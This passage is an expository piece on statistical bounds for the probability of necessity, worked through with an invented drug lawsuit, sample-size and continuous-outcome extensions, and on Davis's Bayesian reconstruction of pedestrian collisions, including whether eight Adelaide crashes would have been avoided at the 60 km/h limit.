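Either study alone would leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. The observational study shows how many exposed people had the outcome, but not how many of them would have had it anyway. The trial doesn't show this either, because it measures how common the outcome would be without the exposure in the whole population rather than among the people who choose the exposure.

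### Bounds without confounding

Under exogeneity, the unexposed people show how often the outcome would have occurred among the exposed, so one study is enough. The bounds become

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(Y = 0 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1))

Robins and Greenland first derived bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) in 1989. The lower bound is the excess risk ratio, or zero if that ratio is negative. In the example of the 1,000 pedestrians, the two risks alone put PN between 0.6 and 1. PN would be 1 if speeding cars would have missed every pedestrian hit by a slower car, perhaps by passing before the pedestrian stepped out.

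The upper bound on PN is below 1 only if the risks in the exposed and unexposed groups add up to more than 1. If 80% of exposed people and 60% of unexposed people fall ill, PN is between 0.25 and 0.5. Most diseases and accidents are far rarer than this, so the upper bound is 1. Without monotonicity, comparing two groups cannot show that a rare injury probably would have happened anyway.

### Correcting for confounding

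Monotonicity empties the cells c₁ and c₀, because the exposure then never prevents the outcome. This leaves one possible value of PN, the lower of the two combined bounds. Tian and Pearl rewrite it as the excess risk ratio plus a correction:

PN = excess risk ratio + [P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y)

The correction compares the actual risk among unexposed people with the risk the whole population would face if nobody had the exposure. The two risks are equal when there is no confounding.

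For rifleman A's shot, the excess risk ratio was 1 although PN was zero. The prisoner never dies when A holds fire, but if someone always stopped A from shooting, B would still kill the prisoner half the time. The correction is therefore (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, and adding it to the excess risk ratio gives the correct PN of zero.

Dividing by P(x, y) can turn a small bias into a large one. If 1% of the population had both the exposure and the outcome, a confounding bias of half a percentage point changes PN by 50 percentage points.

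An analyst without a trial can sometimes estimate P(Y₀ = 1) by adjusting for confounders. In the Utah study, the analyst would find the leukaemia death rate among children with low exposure at each altitude, then average those rates, weighting each by the share of all the children who lived at that altitude. The result is correct if altitude is the only confounder.

Combining the two kinds of study also provides a partial test of monotonicity, which implies that

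P(Y₁ = 1) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(Y₀ = 1)

If the figures violate this, either the exposure sometimes prevents the outcome or the studies drew on different populations. But passing the test is weak evidence of monotonicity. In the coin bet, all three probabilities are one half, so the bet passes even though it violates monotonicity.

The value of a second study depends on what the analyst is willing to assume:

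| Assumptions | One study | A trial and an observational study |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding, monotonicity | PN equals the excess risk ratio | PN equals the excess risk ratio |
| No confounding only | Bounds | Bounds |
| Monotonicity only | 0 to 1 | PN equals the corrected ratio |
| Neither | 0 to 1 | Bounds |

### A lawsuit over a drug

Tian and Pearl apply the method to an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the claimant blames the drug. The manufacturer cites a randomized trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The claimant replies that the trial results are for patients in general, whereas Mr A chose to take the drug and died after taking it. The claimant also produces data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. The manufacturer objects that such data may be badly biased, because terminally ill patients might be more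 inclined to take a drug that eases their symptoms.

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Own choice, drug | Own choice, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The excess risk ratio from the trial is (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016, or 0.125, which is far below the one half that the claimant needs. But the lower bound from the combined data is

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

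so PN is exactly 1, and the claimant wins.

According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 patients who made their own choice would have died without it. Among these 2,000, 28 patients who did not take the drug died. They account for all the deaths that would have happened without it, so neither of the two drug users who died would have died otherwise. The manufacturer was wrong about the direction of the bias, since the terminally ill patients in these data avoided the drug.

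The correction formula gives the same answer. Patients who chose the drug died much less often than those who did not, so the excess risk ratio in the observational study is −13. Adding the correction, (0.028 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 14, gives 1. The result does not depend on monotonicity here, because no drug user would have died without the drug and the cells a₁ and c₁ are both empty.

The drug is still not very dangerous to other patients. Based on the same data, the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the drug would have killed a patient who survived without taking it, is between 0.2% and 3.1%.

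### One more death in the trial

Pearl made up the numbers to produce an extreme result and set sampling error aside. With groups of 1,000, sampling error would undermine the claimant's argument. The lower bound depends on a difference of 0.001 (0.015 − 0.014), while the standard error of the trial's untreated death rate is √(0.014 × 0.986 / 1,000), or about 0.0037. If 15 untreated patients had died in the trial instead of 14, the lower bound would have been 0 instead of 1, and PN could have been anywhere from 0 to 1.

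If only 13 untreated patients in the trial had died, the trial would have contradicted the observational study. The trial's death rate would imply 26 deaths among the 2,000 patients in the observational study if none of them took the drug, but 28 died without taking it. If the true untreated death rate is exactly 14 in 1,000 and the observational figures are correct, about 43% of trials this size would record 15 or more untreated deaths and give a lower bound of zero. About 46% would record 13 or fewer and contradict the observational study, and about 11% would record exactly 14.

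A caption in the 2000 paper gives the deaths in thousands, although the calculations use groups of 1,000 patients. Even with a million patients in each group, the standard error of the lower bound would be about 0.14.

The argument also requires both studies to represent the same population. Patients who volunteer for a trial are often healthier than other patients. If this difference lowered the trial's untreated death rate by one in 1,000, the calculated lower bound would be too high by 1, which is the full range of a probability.

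### How many cases are enough

*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many people researchers need to estimate such bounds to a chosen precision. Its main example is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it. For a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 1,921 people in the trial and 1,921 in the observational study are enough. An earlier method required 6,147 in the trial.

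The lower figure assumes independent random samples from the same population, errors that roughly follow a normal distribution, and one term in the formula that clearly determines the bound. If two terms are nearly tied, the errors may not be normal, and Cheng and colleagues use a numerical method instead. The figure of 1,921 allows for the worst case, in which every probability is near one half. In two simulated examples, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people in each study.

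PN can require far larger samples, because its bounds divide by P(x, y). In the drug lawsuit, P(x, y) is 0.001, so an error of 0.00005 in the numerator changes the lower bound by 0.05. A margin of 0.05 would require about 32 million patients in each of the four groups, by the same kind of calculation. A court is therefore unlikely to have enough data on a rare injury to use the combined bounds with confidence.

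Larger samples make the two ends of the range more certain but do not bring them closer together. To narrow the range, researchers must measure something more or make another assumption.

### Measuring more variables

*Causes of Effects*, by Mueller, Li and Pearl, uses the coin bet to show how a third variable can narrow the bounds. For the gambler, recording how the coin landed would be enough to determine PN. Under the matching rule, when the coin lands heads, a bet on heads always wins and a bet on tails always loses, so PN for a winning bet on heads is 1. This assumes that the bet does not influence the coin.

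A third variable can also raise the lower bound on PN when it explains only part of the outcome. In one example of a vaccine trial, 50% of vaccinated people survive a pandemic, compared with 40% of unvaccinated people. For a vaccinated survivor, the probability that they would have died without the vaccine (PN) is at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the population consists of two equally large ancestry groups. In one, the vaccine raises survival from 20% to 75%, and in the other it lowers survival from 60% to 25%. The benefit and the harm largely cancel in the overall figures. Analysing the groups separately and combining the results raises the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.55.

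That figure is for a survivor of unknown ancestry. For a survivor known to belong to the group that benefits, PN is at least 0.55/0.75, or 0.73. For a survivor from the other group, PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

Measuring another variable can lower the upper bound too. In a study of 700 patients, 314 of the 464 who chose to take a drug recovered (68%), compared with 127 of the 236 who did not (54%). The manufacturer wants to credit the drug. But men were more likely than women both to take it and to recover:

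| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 of 110 | 13 of 120 |
| Men | 313 of 354 | 114 of 116 |

If the analyst uses sex only to correct the average effect, PN could still be as high as 0.33, so the drug might have caused about 104 of the 314 recoveries. Analyzing each sex separately gives a much lower upper bound. Only 2 of the 116 men without the drug failed to recover, or 1.7%. At that rate, about 6 of the 354 men who took it would have failed to recover without it. Adding the one woman who recovered, the drug could have caused at most 7 of the 314 recoveries, so PN is at most 0.02. This result assumes that sex is the only confounder. If men who felt worse were more likely to take the drug, more of them might have needed it to recover.

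These methods require data on how the variables occur together. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* extends them to cases where the analyst has data on each variable separately, such as outcomes by age and outcomes by sex but not by both. Each set of data adds constraints to the linear programme. In 1,000 randomly generated examples with six such variables, the average width of the range for PNS fell from 0.397 to 0.317. Using only the best of the six gave most of this improvement, reducing the width to 0.325. The narrower range depends on the assumption that the cause does not affect any of these variables.

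The paper also adds a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome, such as inflammation that a drug reduces. In simulations with one confounder and one mediator, the average width of the range fell from 0.283 to 0.231, compared with 0.242 using the confounder alone. Adding the mediator requires a stronger assumption, that the measured confounders account for everything that would otherwise link the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. It also makes the equations nonlinear, so a solver may stop before it finds the true minimum or maximum and report too narrow a range. An analyst can apply the same constraints to PN, but the simulations measured only PNS.

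### Outcomes measured on a scale

Many harms are a matter of degree, such as a loss of income or a low birth weight. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) define a version of PN with two thresholds. They apply it to 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, treating not smoking as the cause and a healthy birth weight as the outcome. Here PN is the probability that a baby who weighed at least 3,000 grams, and whose mother did not smoke, would have weighed less than 2,500 grams had she smoked.

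With a single threshold, this would be an ordinary yes-or-no outcome, and monotonicity and the absence of confounding would determine PN exactly. The gap between the thresholds prevents this. Monotonicity implies that smoking would not have made a baby of 3,200 grams heavier, but the baby might have been 50 or 900 grams lighter.

Chaoge and colleagues assume that there is no confounding once they adjust for the mother's age, education, race and other characteristics. This puts the average probability between 0.063 and 0.143. Adding monotonicity lowers the upper bound to 0.088. If they instead assume that babies who would be relatively heavy without maternal smoking would also tend to be relatively heavy with it, because of genetics and nutrition, the upper bound is 0.097. Unlike monotonicity, this assumption allows smoking to increase some babies' weights. The estimates of the upper bounds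 have standard deviations of nearly 0.03, so the difference between 0.088 and 0.097 is well within sampling error.

To use the second assumption, they need a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. Their copula has a correlation parameter, ρ, which measures how closely a baby's two possible weights are related. They cannot estimate ρ from the data, because each baby has only one actual weight. Requiring ρ to be at least zero gives the 0.097, and an expert who could justify a narrower range for ρ would get narrower bounds.

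Their simulations give reason to be careful with such expert ranges. They generated data with three types of copula and three strengths of dependence, and analysed all nine cases with one type. When they restricted ρ to an expert range, the reported interval lay entirely above the true average in all nine cases, including the three where they had used the correct copula. When they required only that ρ was not negative, the interval contained the true average in eight of the nine. They still regard the method as fairly robust, because the bounds changed little from one type of copula to another.

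Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, examine an assumption that replaces the range with a single value. Under comonotonicity, people keep the same rank order with and without the exposure. For example, if one baby would be heavier than another when neither mother smokes, it would not be lighter when both do. For a yes-or-no outcome, the exposure either never prevents the outcome or never causes it. The assumption makes the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) identifiable for outcomes on a scale, and in simulations the paper's estimates of related quantities were stable with 1,000 cases.

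In the birth-weight study, comonotonicity corresponds to ρ = 1. If it held among mothers with the same measured characteristics, the average probability would equal the lower bound, 0.063. Kawakami and Tian note that data generally cannot test the assumption. It would fail if smoking reduced some babies' weight by 800 grams and hardly affected others of similar weight, because the babies' order in the ranking would then change.

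## Eight pedestrian collisions: physical model, evidence and results

A crash investigator usually has well-established equations but lacks some of the numbers to put into them. *Bayesian reconstruction of traffic accidents* (Davis, 2003) shows how much the missing numbers can matter, using a teaching example by Greatrix. In Carlisle, England, a seven-year-old boy tried to cross the road ahead of a car. The driver braked to a stop, leaving a 22-metre skid mark, and hit the boy 12 metres along it. The speed limit was 30 mph (13.4 m/s).

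Test skids after the collision suggested that the car had slowed at 7.24 m/s², so it was travelling at 17.8 m/s (40 mph) when the skid mark began. Greatrix assumed a reaction time of 1.33 seconds, which means the driver noticed the boy from 35.7 metres away. At 30 mph the car would have stopped in 30.2 metres, so speeding was a but-for cause. But Davis points out that another expert could assume a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.0 second. On those figures, the driver was only about 5 mph over the limit and would have hit the boy even if driving at 30 mph.

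Investigators commonly deal with unknown quantities by repeating the calculation with different values. If the conclusion changes, as it does here, they still don't know which conclusion is more probable. In his 2001 study, Davis instead gave each unknown quantity a probability distribution and calculated the probability that the collision would not have happened at the speed limit. He wrote that nobody had yet assessed the uncertainty of such counterfactual claims about crashes, but in 2003 he credited Wood and O'Riordain with calculating a probability of this kind in 1994.

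### From speed to injury

The 2001 model describes a driver who notices a pedestrian, brakes hard and hits the pedestrian with the front of the car. It has five background variables:

- v, the car's speed when the driver notices the danger
- x, the distance from the front of the car to the point of impact at that moment
- tₚ, the driver's reaction time
- tₛ, the delay between the start of braking and the start of the skid mark
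- f, the friction between the tyres and the road, which sets the braking deceleration at f times g (9.81 m/s²)

The impact speed vᵢ follows from these in one of three ways:

- vᵢ = v, if x < vtₚ
- vᵢ = 0, if x > vtₚ + v²/(2fg)
- vᵢ = √(v² − 2fg(x − vtₚ)), otherwise

In the first case, the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver brakes. In the second, it stops in time, and in the third, it hits the pedestrian while braking.

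Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its driver notices a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. The driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the coefficient of friction is 0.7. The car covers 30 metres before braking and needs another 29.1 metres to stop, for a total of 59.1 metres. It therefore hits the pedestrian at 11.2 m/s, or 40 km/h.

The length of the skid mark is the braking distance minus the part of it that leaves no mark:

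skid length = v²/(2fg) − (vtₛ − fgtₛ²/2)

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car in the example brakes for 5.7 metres before the mark begins and leaves a mark of 23.4 metres. In braking tests by Garrott and Guenther, measured lengths typically differed from theoretical ones by about 11%, so Davis added a random error of about 10%. He treated a second measurement, from the point of impact to the end of the mark, in the same way. In the example, this length is 9.1 metres.

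For the distance d that the pedestrian is thrown, Davis fitted a line to 55 crash tests with adult dummies:

ln d = −3.43 + 1.61 ln vᵢ + e

Here d is in metres, vᵢ is in km/h, and e is a normally distributed error with a variance of 0.06. A typical throw is about 12 metres at 40 km/h and 24 metres at 60 km/h. With this error, about one throw in twenty would be more than 1.6 times the typical distance for that speed, or less than 1/1.6 of it.

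The last part of the model relates impact speed to injury. For pedestrians aged 15 to 59, with L(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms,

- P(slight injury) = L(4.07 − 0.095vᵢ)
- P(serious injury) = L(7.21 − 0.095vᵢ) − L(4.07 − 0.095vᵢ)
- P(fatal injury) = 1 − L(7.21 − 0.095vᵢ)

Davis's paper prints the expressions inside L with the opposite sign. That must be a misprint, because it would make slight injuries more likely at higher speeds and give serious injuries a negative probability. The corrected formulas give these probabilities:

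| Impact speed | Slight | Serious | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 40 km/h | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 60 km/h | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The figures come from crash data that Ashton published in 1980. The researchers had selected those cases partly by how badly the pedestrian was hurt, and Davis explains how he allowed for this in *Relating severity of pedestrian injury to impact speed in vehicle-pedestrian crashes*. He found similar patterns for children and for adults under 60, but more severe injuries at low speeds among older people. An investigator today would need newer figures, since cars have changed shape. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) estimates the risk from 202 recent crashes and accounts for the height of the vehicle's front end.

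### The prior ranges

Davis gave each of the five background variables a uniform prior, meaning that every value within a chosen range is equally probable before he considers the evidence. Wood and O'Riordain had recommended this when nothing more specific is known. He chose the ranges as follows:

- Friction runs from 0.45 to 1.0. Fricke's 1990 manual on reconstruction gives the lower figure for dry asphalt polished by traffic and the upper one for dry, new concrete.
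- Reaction time runs from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The range covers the results that Fambro and colleagues obtained in 1998 by making drivers brake unexpectedly, and its midpoint of 1.5 seconds is a value that investigators often assume.
- The delay before the skid mark runs from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Neptune and colleagues had reported 0.1 to 0.35 seconds for well-adjusted brakes, and Reed and Keskin had reported 0.4 to 0.5 seconds.
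- Speed runs from 5 to 50 m/s (18 to 180 km/h), and distance from 0 to 200 metres. Davis made these two ranges wide enough to include every reasonable possibility.

He also treated the coefficients in the throw and injury formulas as uncertain, using the standard errors from his fits. For example, the coefficient of 1.61 in the throw formula has a standard error of 0.09.

### What the marks and the throw reveal

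Rearranging the skid formula gives the car's initial speed:

v = √(2fgs₁) + fgtₛ

where s₁ is the length of the whole mark. For the 23.4-metre mark in the example, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a friction of 0.5 gives 60 km/h, 0.7 gives 72 km/h and 0.9 gives 83 km/h. If the limit is 60 km/h, the same mark could come from a driver who was obeying it or from one who was far above it. Friction is therefore the most valuable thing to measure at the scene, and test skids like those in Carlisle do so.

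The second length, s₂, is the distance the car still needed to stop when it hit the pedestrian. A driver who noticed the pedestrian from the same place at a lower speed would have stopped in time if the lower speed shortened the total stopping distance by more than s₂. In the example, driving at 60 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 59.1 to 45.2 metres. This reduction of 13.9 metres exceeds the 9.1 metres still needed, so the car would have stopped 4.8 metres short of the pedestrian.

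The same comparison explains the disagreement over the Carlisle collision, where s₂ was 10 metres. The first set of assumptions gives a saving of about 15.5 metres, and the second gives less than 8.

A throw distance is evidence of the impact speed and, when s₂ is known, also of friction. Stopping in 9.1 metres requires a friction of 0.53 from 35 km/h and 0.88 from 45 km/h. But typical throws at those speeds are about 10 and 15 metres, and individual throws commonly differ from these by a quarter, so the throw distance only slightly narrows the range of friction.

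In the earlier example of the braking car, a long throw made it less likely that speeding was a but-for cause, because the investigator knew the initial speed and a violent impact therefore meant late braking. When the investigator knows the lengths of the marks but not the initial speed, a long throw has the opposite effect. It suggests high friction, which implies a higher initial speed.

These measurements don't reveal the driver's reaction time, because the marks begin after the driver has reacted. Davis's results therefore depend on the prior for reaction time. A longer reaction time also has the opposite effect from before. If the marks fix the place where braking began, a driver who reacted slowly must have noticed the pedestrian from further away, and with that extra distance a lower speed would have helped more.

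### How reliable is the throw formula?

In *A Bayesian Approach to Cross-Validation in Pedestrian Accident Reconstruction*, Davis (2011) later compared the two kinds of evidence, the throw and the skid mark, in 15 further staged collisions. They gave consistent impact speeds in 13 of them. In the other two, the estimates differed substantially but agreed once he had identified the reasons and allowed for them. Sample-based methods replace an expert's prior opinion with the results of crash tests. In *Sample-based bayesian accident reconstruction*, their 95% intervals contained the measured speed in almost every test.

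However, staged collisions are more uniform than real ones. The Royal Society's *Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a guide for judges, describes throw calculations as generally robust for a full frontal impact. It cites one well-known recommendation to give the speed to within 5 mph either way and another to use a wider range. A car with a low front may not bring an adult up to its own speed, in which case the adult lands closer than expected. A small child is more likely to reach the car's full speed and travel slightly further.

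Collisions at the edge of a car are much harder to reconstruct. The guide describes Neale and colleagues' analysis of 21 collisions recorded on video. One published throw formula underestimated speeds by a factor of about 1.5 when the pedestrian barely overlapped the car's front corner, and about 3 when the pedestrian was beside the car. Davis limited his 2001 study to frontal impacts.

### Setting the speed to 60 km/h

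In the twin network, Davis fixed the hypothetical speed v* at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s). The formula for the hypothetical impact speed vᵢ* is the one for vᵢ with v* in place of v and the same distance, reaction time and friction. The probability of avoiding the collision is the probability that vᵢ* is zero, which Davis estimated from the Gibbs sampling runs described earlier.

In the 2003 article, Davis reported that a similar model at first failed to converge properly when he sampled the distance x directly. The skid marks largely determine how far the car travelled while braking, so x and the reaction time can change only together, which slows a Gibbs sampler. He solved the problem by sampling the distance from the start of braking to the impact, then adding the distance covered during the reaction to get x. He also lengthened the run from 50,000 rounds to 150,000.

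### The crashes in Adelaide

Davis took his cases from a study of road crashes in Adelaide, *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997). University researchers had begun to investigate individual crashes there in detail in 1963, according to *In Depth Crash Investigation at the Centre for Automotive Safety Research*. The 1997 study compared 151 cars in crashes that caused injury with 604 cars that had not crashed, all travelling on roads with a 60 km/h limit. Investigators attended the crashes and estimated the crashed cars' speeds by reconstruction. They measured the other cars' speeds with a laser gun, choosing cars travelling in the same direction as a crashed car, at the same place, time of day and day of the week.

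The risk of such a crash doubled with each additional 5 km/h above 60. Kloeden, McLean and Glonek (2002), in *Reanalysis of travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement in Adelaide*, found a similar increase with a different statistical model. A car at 70 km/h therefore had about four times the risk of a car at 60 km/h, which gives an excess risk ratio of 0.75. For an investigator who knew only the car's speed, 0.75 would be the PN for a crash at 70 km/h relative to 60, if there was no confounding and a higher speed never prevented a crash.

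Kloeden and colleagues say that the study's second volume contains the details of each crash and its reconstruction. Davis found eight pedestrian collisions there that fitted his model. In each, the front of a single vehicle had hit the pedestrian, and there was evidence that the driver had braked before the impact. For each collision, he used the available measurements and the severity of the injury.

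Davis chose these data because they bore on whether to raise the speed limit. The cars that had not crashed averaged about 60 km/h, but 15% were going faster than about 80 km/h, so engineers who followed the usual practice would have considered raising the limit to 80. Davis wanted to know how many of the collisions would have been prevented if everyone had obeyed the existing limit.

### Results

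The table gives the probability that each car was exceeding 60 km/h and the probability that it would have stopped in time if driven at exactly 60 km/h. The next column divides the second probability by the first. The last two columns show the speed at which a car driven at 60 km/h would have hit the pedestrian, from two calculations that use a single value for each unknown.

| Collision | P(speed above 60) | P(avoided at 60) | PN if speeding | Impact speed, midpoint values | Impact speed, Kloeden and colleagues |
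|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 | 8 km/h |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 26 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 14 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 21 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0 | 11 km/h |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 29 km/h | 29 km/h |

Davis concludes that the cars in collisions 2, 3 and 7 were probably speeding and would probably have stopped in time if they had been travelling at the speed limit. The car in collision 8 was probably not speeding, and he considers the other four cases uncertain.

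The figures in the third column are probabilities of avoidance, but the PN for a driver who was speeding is easy to recover. In this model, a faster car always needs more room to stop, so if a car travelling at 55 km/h hit the pedestrian, it would also have done so at 60. Driving at 60 could have prevented the collision only if the car was going faster than that, which means that

P(avoided at 60) = P(speed above 60) × PN

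For collision 7, PN is therefore 0.63/0.91, or 0.69. The figure for collision 8 is much less exact than the others because it is the ratio of two small rounded numbers. It could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.41.

The two measures rank the cases differently. Collision 5 has the highest PN, at 0.87, although its driver was less likely to have been speeding than the drivers in collisions 1 to 4. If that driver was speeding, driving within the limit would very probably have prevented the collision. The driver in collision 6 was probably within the limit, but PN is 0.69 if he or she was speeding.

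A court would need to know which measure applies. On the physical evidence alone, the probability of avoidance exceeds one half in collisions 2, 3, 5 and 7. If a reliable witness or a camera proved only that the driver had been above 60 km/h, PN would be the relevant figure, and claims in collisions 1, 4 and 6 would also meet the "more probable than not" standard. A camera would usually also show the car's speed, which would change the probability again.

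### Adding up the eight collisions

The probabilities of avoidance add up to 3.8, so Davis estimates that obeying the speed limit would have prevented 3.8 of the eight collisions. Calculations with single values give lower totals. When Davis used the midpoint of each prior range, the car would have stopped in time in three of the eight cases. With the speeds that Kloeden and colleagues had estimated using their own braking model, it would have stopped in time in only one.

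The two methods differ by two collisions because of small differences in speed. In collisions 3 and 7, the car just stops in time under one method and hits the pedestrian at 8 or 11 km/h under the other. Both methods count each collision as either prevented or not, whereas the probabilities allow partial counts. Collisions 2, 3 and 7 therefore add 2.0 to the total instead of 3, and collisions 1, 4, 5 and 6 add 1.7 instead of 0.

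The single-value methods did better at estimating the cars' actual initial speeds. Davis found that their estimates were reasonably close to the averages from his sampler, provided the investigator had sensible values for the unmeasured inputs. An error of a few kilometres per hour matters little in a speed estimate, but it can reverse the conclusion about whether the car would have stopped.

If the eight outcomes were independent, the number of prevented collisions would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so two or five would also be quite plausible. But the outcomes are not fully independent, because an error in the assumed range of friction would affect every case.

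The average probability is 0.47 per collision. Using this average as an accident reduction factor would assign 0.47 to each pedestrian, even though the probability based on the evidence is 0.76 for one of them and 0.03 for another.

### How much do the priors matter?

The marks in the worked example, 23.4 metres long with 9.1 metres after the impact, can be used to test the priors. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the delay before the mark is 0.3 seconds, that the measurements are exact, and that all the friction values within the chosen range remain equally probable. The results are then:

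| Friction | Reaction time | P(speed above 60) | P(avoided at 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 s | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 2.5 s | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 to 1.0 | 0.5 s | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 to 1.0 | 2.5 s | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The first row uses the ranges from the 2001 study. The second uses the narrower friction range that Davis adopted in 2003, when he took 0.9 as a reasonable upper limit for most roads. This change alone raises the probability of avoidance by 0.10. Fixing the reaction time at either end of its range changes the probability by at most 0.07, although no evidence from the scene helps to estimate the reaction time.

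A narrower range makes very low and very high speeds less probable. This favours the claimant when the skid mark is long, because it mostly removes the possibility that the driver was within the limit, but not when the mark is short, because it then mostly removes the possibility of speeding.

The uniform prior for speed is harder to defend. Before any evidence, it implies a probability of 0.74 that a driver is exceeding 60 km/h, and it makes 170 km/h as likely as 60. The Adelaide researchers had measured the speed of ordinary traffic at the crash sites, which averaged about 60 km/h. Using these measured speeds as the prior would pull the estimates towards 60, lowering the probability of speeding for the faster cars and raising it for the slowest.

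The choice of prior has a modest effect if the skid marks are informative. If the evidence alone put a car's speed at 72 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the probability of speeding would be 0.88 with a uniform prior and 0.86 with a normal prior that matches the measured traffic (an average of 60 km/h, with 15% of cars above 80 km/h). The choice would matter more in a case without usable skid marks.

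### Pedestrians who keep moving

The 2001 model counts a collision as avoided only if the car stops before the point of impact. But a slower car also arrives later, by which time a pedestrian who keeps moving may have crossed its path. Leaving this out removes one way the pedestrian could have escaped and does not change what the evidence implies about the actual crash, so it can only lower the estimated probability that a speeding driver would have avoided the collision at 60 km/h.

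Suppose the friction in the worked example was 0.6 instead of 0.7, and the driver reacted in 1.5 seconds. The marks then imply an initial speed of 66 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car would still have reached the pedestrian, but three-quarters of a second later. A child running at 4 m/s covers 3 metres in that time and might well have been clear of the car, but an adult walking at 1.4 m/s covers only about 1 metre.

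In 2003, Davis changed the rule so that a collision also counted as avoided if the pedestrian could travel another 3 metres before the car arrived. He applied the new version to the Carlisle collision and to two of the fatal collisions the Adelaide unit had investigated, using a range of running speeds suited to each child's age and sex.

In Carlisle, the car was most probably travelling at about 45 mph, with a likely range of 35 to 55 mph. The probability that the driver was within the 30 mph limit was essentially zero, and the collision would very probably have been avoided at 30 mph. The second expert's doubts therefore mattered little once Davis had considered all the plausible values together. Davis's estimate is higher than the 40 mph that Greatrix calculated, partly because Davis allowed for the speed the car lost before the mark began.

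In the first Adelaide case, a five-year-old boy ran out from behind a parked car, paused in the middle of the road and then ran across the far lane. The skid mark was 23.5 metres long, including 8.1 metres after the impact. Davis put the probability that the driver was exceeding the 60 km/h limit at 0.985 and the probability of avoidance at 0.84, so PN for a speeding driver is about 0.85. In the second case, a car hit a nine-year-old girl and left a skid mark of only 14.9 metres. The probability of speeding was about 0.5 and that of avoidance about 0.27. Davis considered it difficult to hold that driver liable.

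The change makes no difference for a pedestrian who stops in the car's path, as in the simulations of residential streets that Davis reported in 2006. Neither version includes steering. A driver with more time might have swerved around the pedestrian, which is another reason to expect the 2001 figures to understate the probability of avoidance.

### Collisions that would have been less severe

At 60 km/h, many of the drivers who could not have stopped would have hit the pedestrian more slowly. In the example with a friction of 0.6, the impact speed falls from 37 to 15 km/h. By Davis's injury formula, this lowers an adult's probability of serious or fatal injury from 0.37 to 0.07. The model still counts this as a collision that the limit would not have prevented, so it leaves out the reduction in injury risk.

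The omission can be large. The NHMRC Road Accident Research Unit's *Vehicle Travel Speeds and the incidence of Fatal Pedestrian Collisions* analysed 176 fatal collisions in the Adelaide area between 1983 and 1991. It estimated that if vehicles had been travelling 5 km/h slower, 30% fewer collisions would have been fatal, but only 10% would have been avoided. By this estimate, in about two-thirds of the cases where the pedestrian would have lived, the car would still have hit them.

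The simulations of residential streets in Minnesota gave a similar result when the researchers added the injury model. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation, the rate of severe collisions depended on speed as well as traffic volume, and ranged from 1 to 25 per 1,000 conflicts.

Researchers could also compare predictions from reconstructions of this kind with later events. Anderson, McLean and colleagues (1997), in *Vehicle travel speeds and the incidence of fatal pedestrian crashes*, used the 176 fatal cases to estimate the effects of lower speeds. South Australia later introduced 50 km/h limits on many roads. CASR, the Adelaide unit's successor, reports in *Pedestrian collisions in South Australia* that pedestrian casualties fell by 36% on those roads, and considers the falls comparable with the speed-related reductions predicted in 1997. But casualties also fell by 15%,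 beyond the longer-term decline, on main roads where the limit stayed at 60 km/h. Drivers may have slowed down there too, or something else may have made the roads safer. Even a perfect match in the totals would not show that the probabilities for individual collisions were right, because errors in different cases can cancel out.

### Collisions without skid marks

Davis included only collisions with evidence of braking, so his eight cases are not typical of all pedestrian collisions. In collisions without such evidence, a lower speed would less often have allowed the car to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a driver who hit a pedestrian before starting to brake could have stopped in time from 60 km/h only if the car was actually going faster than about 109 km/h. The average probability of avoidance for all frontal pedestrian collisions on these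 roads is therefore probably lower than 0.47, at least if avoidance means stopping in time.

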